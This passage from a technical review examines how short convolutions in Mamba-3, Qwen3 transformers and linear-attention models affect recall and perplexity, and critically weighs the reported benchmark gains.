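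But Mamba-3's extra term doesn't join two tokens as the short convolution does. In the hand-worked recall example, the scan multiplies the value "2" by a B_t that contains the key "A". In the extra term, B and x both come from the previous token, so no product combines the key of one token with the content of the next. The current token can change how strongly the state takes in the previous one, but only through a single number per head.

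A Mamba-3 layer that receives unmixed tokens therefore cannot store a pair directly. Two layers could do it if the first passed on the previous token and the second stored the pair. If trained models work like this, their induction circuit would resemble a transformer's, and the residual stream at the value would contain information about the key. This is an inference from the equations that circuit studies would have to confirm.

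With 1.5 billion parameters, Mamba-3 scored 0.6 points higher on average than Gated DeltaNet, the next best model, across a set of language benchmarks. The margin is small compared with the 1 to 4 points by which Allen-Zhu saw scores on single benchmarks vary between seeds, although averaging reduces such noise. Mamba-3 also has extra normalisation and a state whose entries can rotate, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the convolution. The result does show that a recurrent language model can be competitive without a separate short convolution.

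### Adding convolutions to transformers

A transformer can already read the previous token through attention, so any gain from a convolution means that a dedicated local route is still useful. Tian, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Convolution for Large Language Models Technical Report*, trained the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a transformer, with convolutions on its queries, keys and values. They report perplexity on Wikipedia text and the average loss near the end of training:

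| Kernel width | Perplexity | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| No convolution | 13.42 | 2.514 |
| 2 tokens | 12.99 | 2.489 |
| 3 tokens | 12.79 | 2.480 |
| 4 tokens | 13.13 | 2.488 |

A kernel two tokens wide, which covers only the current and previous tokens, already gives about two thirds of the best improvement. *2Mamba2Furious* similarly found that widths above two added little in Mamba-2.

The evidence that three-token kernels are better than two- or four-token ones is weaker than it looks in the table. Tian and colleagues tested a convolution at this position in two other comparisons and reported perplexities of 12.85 and 13.05. Judging by the parameter counts, both models had four-token kernels, like the one that scored 13.13. The three runs may differ in whether they add the input back to the convolution's output, but their perplexities span 0.28, which is more than the gap between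 the two- and three-token kernels.

They also tried the convolution on one kind of vector at a time. Applying it only to the values lowered the training loss by 0.018, compared with 0.006 for the keys and 0.003 for the queries. Only the gain from the values exceeds the spread of 0.011 among the three similar runs. A convolution on either the keys or the values was enough for recall in one-layer attention on MQAR, while one on the queries did nothing. The convolution on the queries was similarly weak in the language model. The small gain from the keys is also plausible, because a model with 28 layers can form previous-token heads without a convolution. A convolution on the values changes what attention copies, so each copied vector also contains some of the preceding text.

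Adding a SiLU activation after the convolution raised perplexity from 12.79 to 13.06, and Allen-Zhu likewise saw no benefit from SiLU in transformers. The convolution would need a nonlinearity to detect ordered pairs by itself. If a purely linear convolution works at least as well, then in these transformers it probably mixes nearby tokens, while attention and the MLPs recognize particular combinations. Mamba might differ, because its scan follows the convolution directly.

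Tian and colleagues report higher average accuracy on seven benchmarks in every setting, by 1.6 to 3.8 points. Much of the gain comes from WSC, a test of what pronouns refer to. In the largest run, the WSC score rose from 36.5% to 54.8%, but guessing would give 50%, well above the lower score. Without WSC, the average gain in that run falls from 3.8 to 1.3 points, and the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens goes from a gain of 1.6 points to a loss of 0.4.

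The size of the benefit also depends on the rest of the transformer. Sieberling and colleagues repeated their comparison with QK-norm, which rescales queries and keys before attention compares them. A fixed convolution then lowered perplexity only from 18.69 to 18.56. Qwen3 also has QK-norm, but its gain was several times larger. The two teams used different model sizes, learning rates and amounts of data, any of which could explain the difference.

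### Kernels that depend on the input

A fixed convolution gives the previous token the same weight in a channel at every position. Sieberling and colleagues illustrate why this might be a limitation with "the old can opener" and "the old can swim". The first three words are the same, but they belong together differently depending on the fourth. In their dynamic convolution, the model computes the kernel afresh at each token:

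```
y_t = w_0(t) x_t + w_-1(t) x_(t-1) + w_-2(t) x_(t-2) + w_-3(t) x_(t-3)
```

A full matrix for producing the convolution weights would roughly double the size of the model. The models therefore either share weights within groups of channels or compute the weights from a small number of intermediate values, 16 in some models. As in a Canon layer, the model adds the convolution's output to the original vector.

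To test the idea, they modified MQAR so that keys are one to three tokens long. A marker after each key gives its length, so the convolution has to collect three tokens at one marker and two at another. One-layer transformers with dynamic convolutions did better than those with fixed ones. On another recall test with keys and values of varying length, accuracy was 30% without convolutions, 51% with fixed ones and 73% with dynamic ones.

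In language models of 150 million to 2 billion parameters, an ordinary transformer needed about 1.33 times as much computation to reach the same loss as one with dynamic convolutions on its queries, keys and values, and 1.60 times as much as one with dynamic convolutions after every linear layer. The extra operations slow training by about 8% in the first case and 22 to 25% in the second. Replacing fixed convolutions with dynamic ones improved Mamba-2 from 19.30 to 18.72 and Gated DeltaNet from 18.75 to 17.95.

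It is tempting to credit all of this to better local mixing, but a test of different kernel widths in the 300-million-parameter transformer suggests otherwise:

| Dynamic kernel width | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No convolution | 19.12 |
| 1 token | 18.42 |
| 2 tokens | 18.17 |
| 3 tokens | 18.08 |
| 4 tokens | 18.10 |
| 6 tokens | 18.10 |

A kernel one token wide only rescales each channel by an amount that depends on the current input, so it doesn't mix tokens. Yet it achieves about 70% of the four-token kernel's improvement and beats the fixed four-token convolution, which reached 18.66. The extra parameters don't explain this, because a transformer with a wider MLP and even more parameters reached only 18.99.

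Most of the gain in this transformer comes from input-dependent scaling, and about 0.3 points of perplexity come from using earlier tokens. Input-dependent scaling may also account for most of the gain from dynamic convolutions in Mamba-2. Training that model with a dynamic kernel one token wide would show how much of its improvement depends on earlier tokens.

### Recall in models that all have the convolution

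In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) compared four recurrent language models of about 340 million parameters, including GLA and Gated DeltaNet. All four apply a four-token convolution to queries, keys and values. Lindqvist and Orvieto describe this convolution as a shortcut that lets a single layer perform induction. Because they kept it the same throughout the comparison, their results show how well the models recall with it but don't measure how much it contributes to recall.

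The models still had trouble recalling pairs of adjacent tokens over long distances. When a rare word appeared for the second time after the same preceding token, their loss was 0.13 to 0.24 nats higher than that of ordinary attention if the first appearance was within 511 tokens, and 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher if it was further back. The convolution can join the two tokens equally well in both cases, so the larger gap must come from difficulty keeping the pair in the state or retrieving it.

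Much of this weakness comes from training. DeltaNet, the version of Gated DeltaNet without decay, predicted 56% of the tokens correctly when repeating a passage of 2,048 tokens, compared with 95.4% for attention. After extra training on copying, DeltaNet reached 99.8% on passages twice as long, with the same architecture and state size.

Lindqvist and Orvieto also counted how often ordinary text requires this kind of recall. Only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare pair that had already occurred in the same context. Removing the convolution from Mamba-2 raised the average loss by about 0.049 nats. As a rough estimate, if recall explained that whole increase, the loss on each of those tokens would have to rise by almost 3 nats, making the right token about 17 times less likely.

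Mamba-2 would have to lose most of its ability to recall for that to happen. It seems more likely that a good part of the benefit falls on other tokens, for example where the convolution helps assemble a word that the tokenizer has split. The estimate combines different models, texts and tokenizers, so it gives only an order of magnitude. Comparing the losses of the two Mamba-2 models separately on repeated rare pairs and on all other tokens would directly measure how much of the benefit falls on each.
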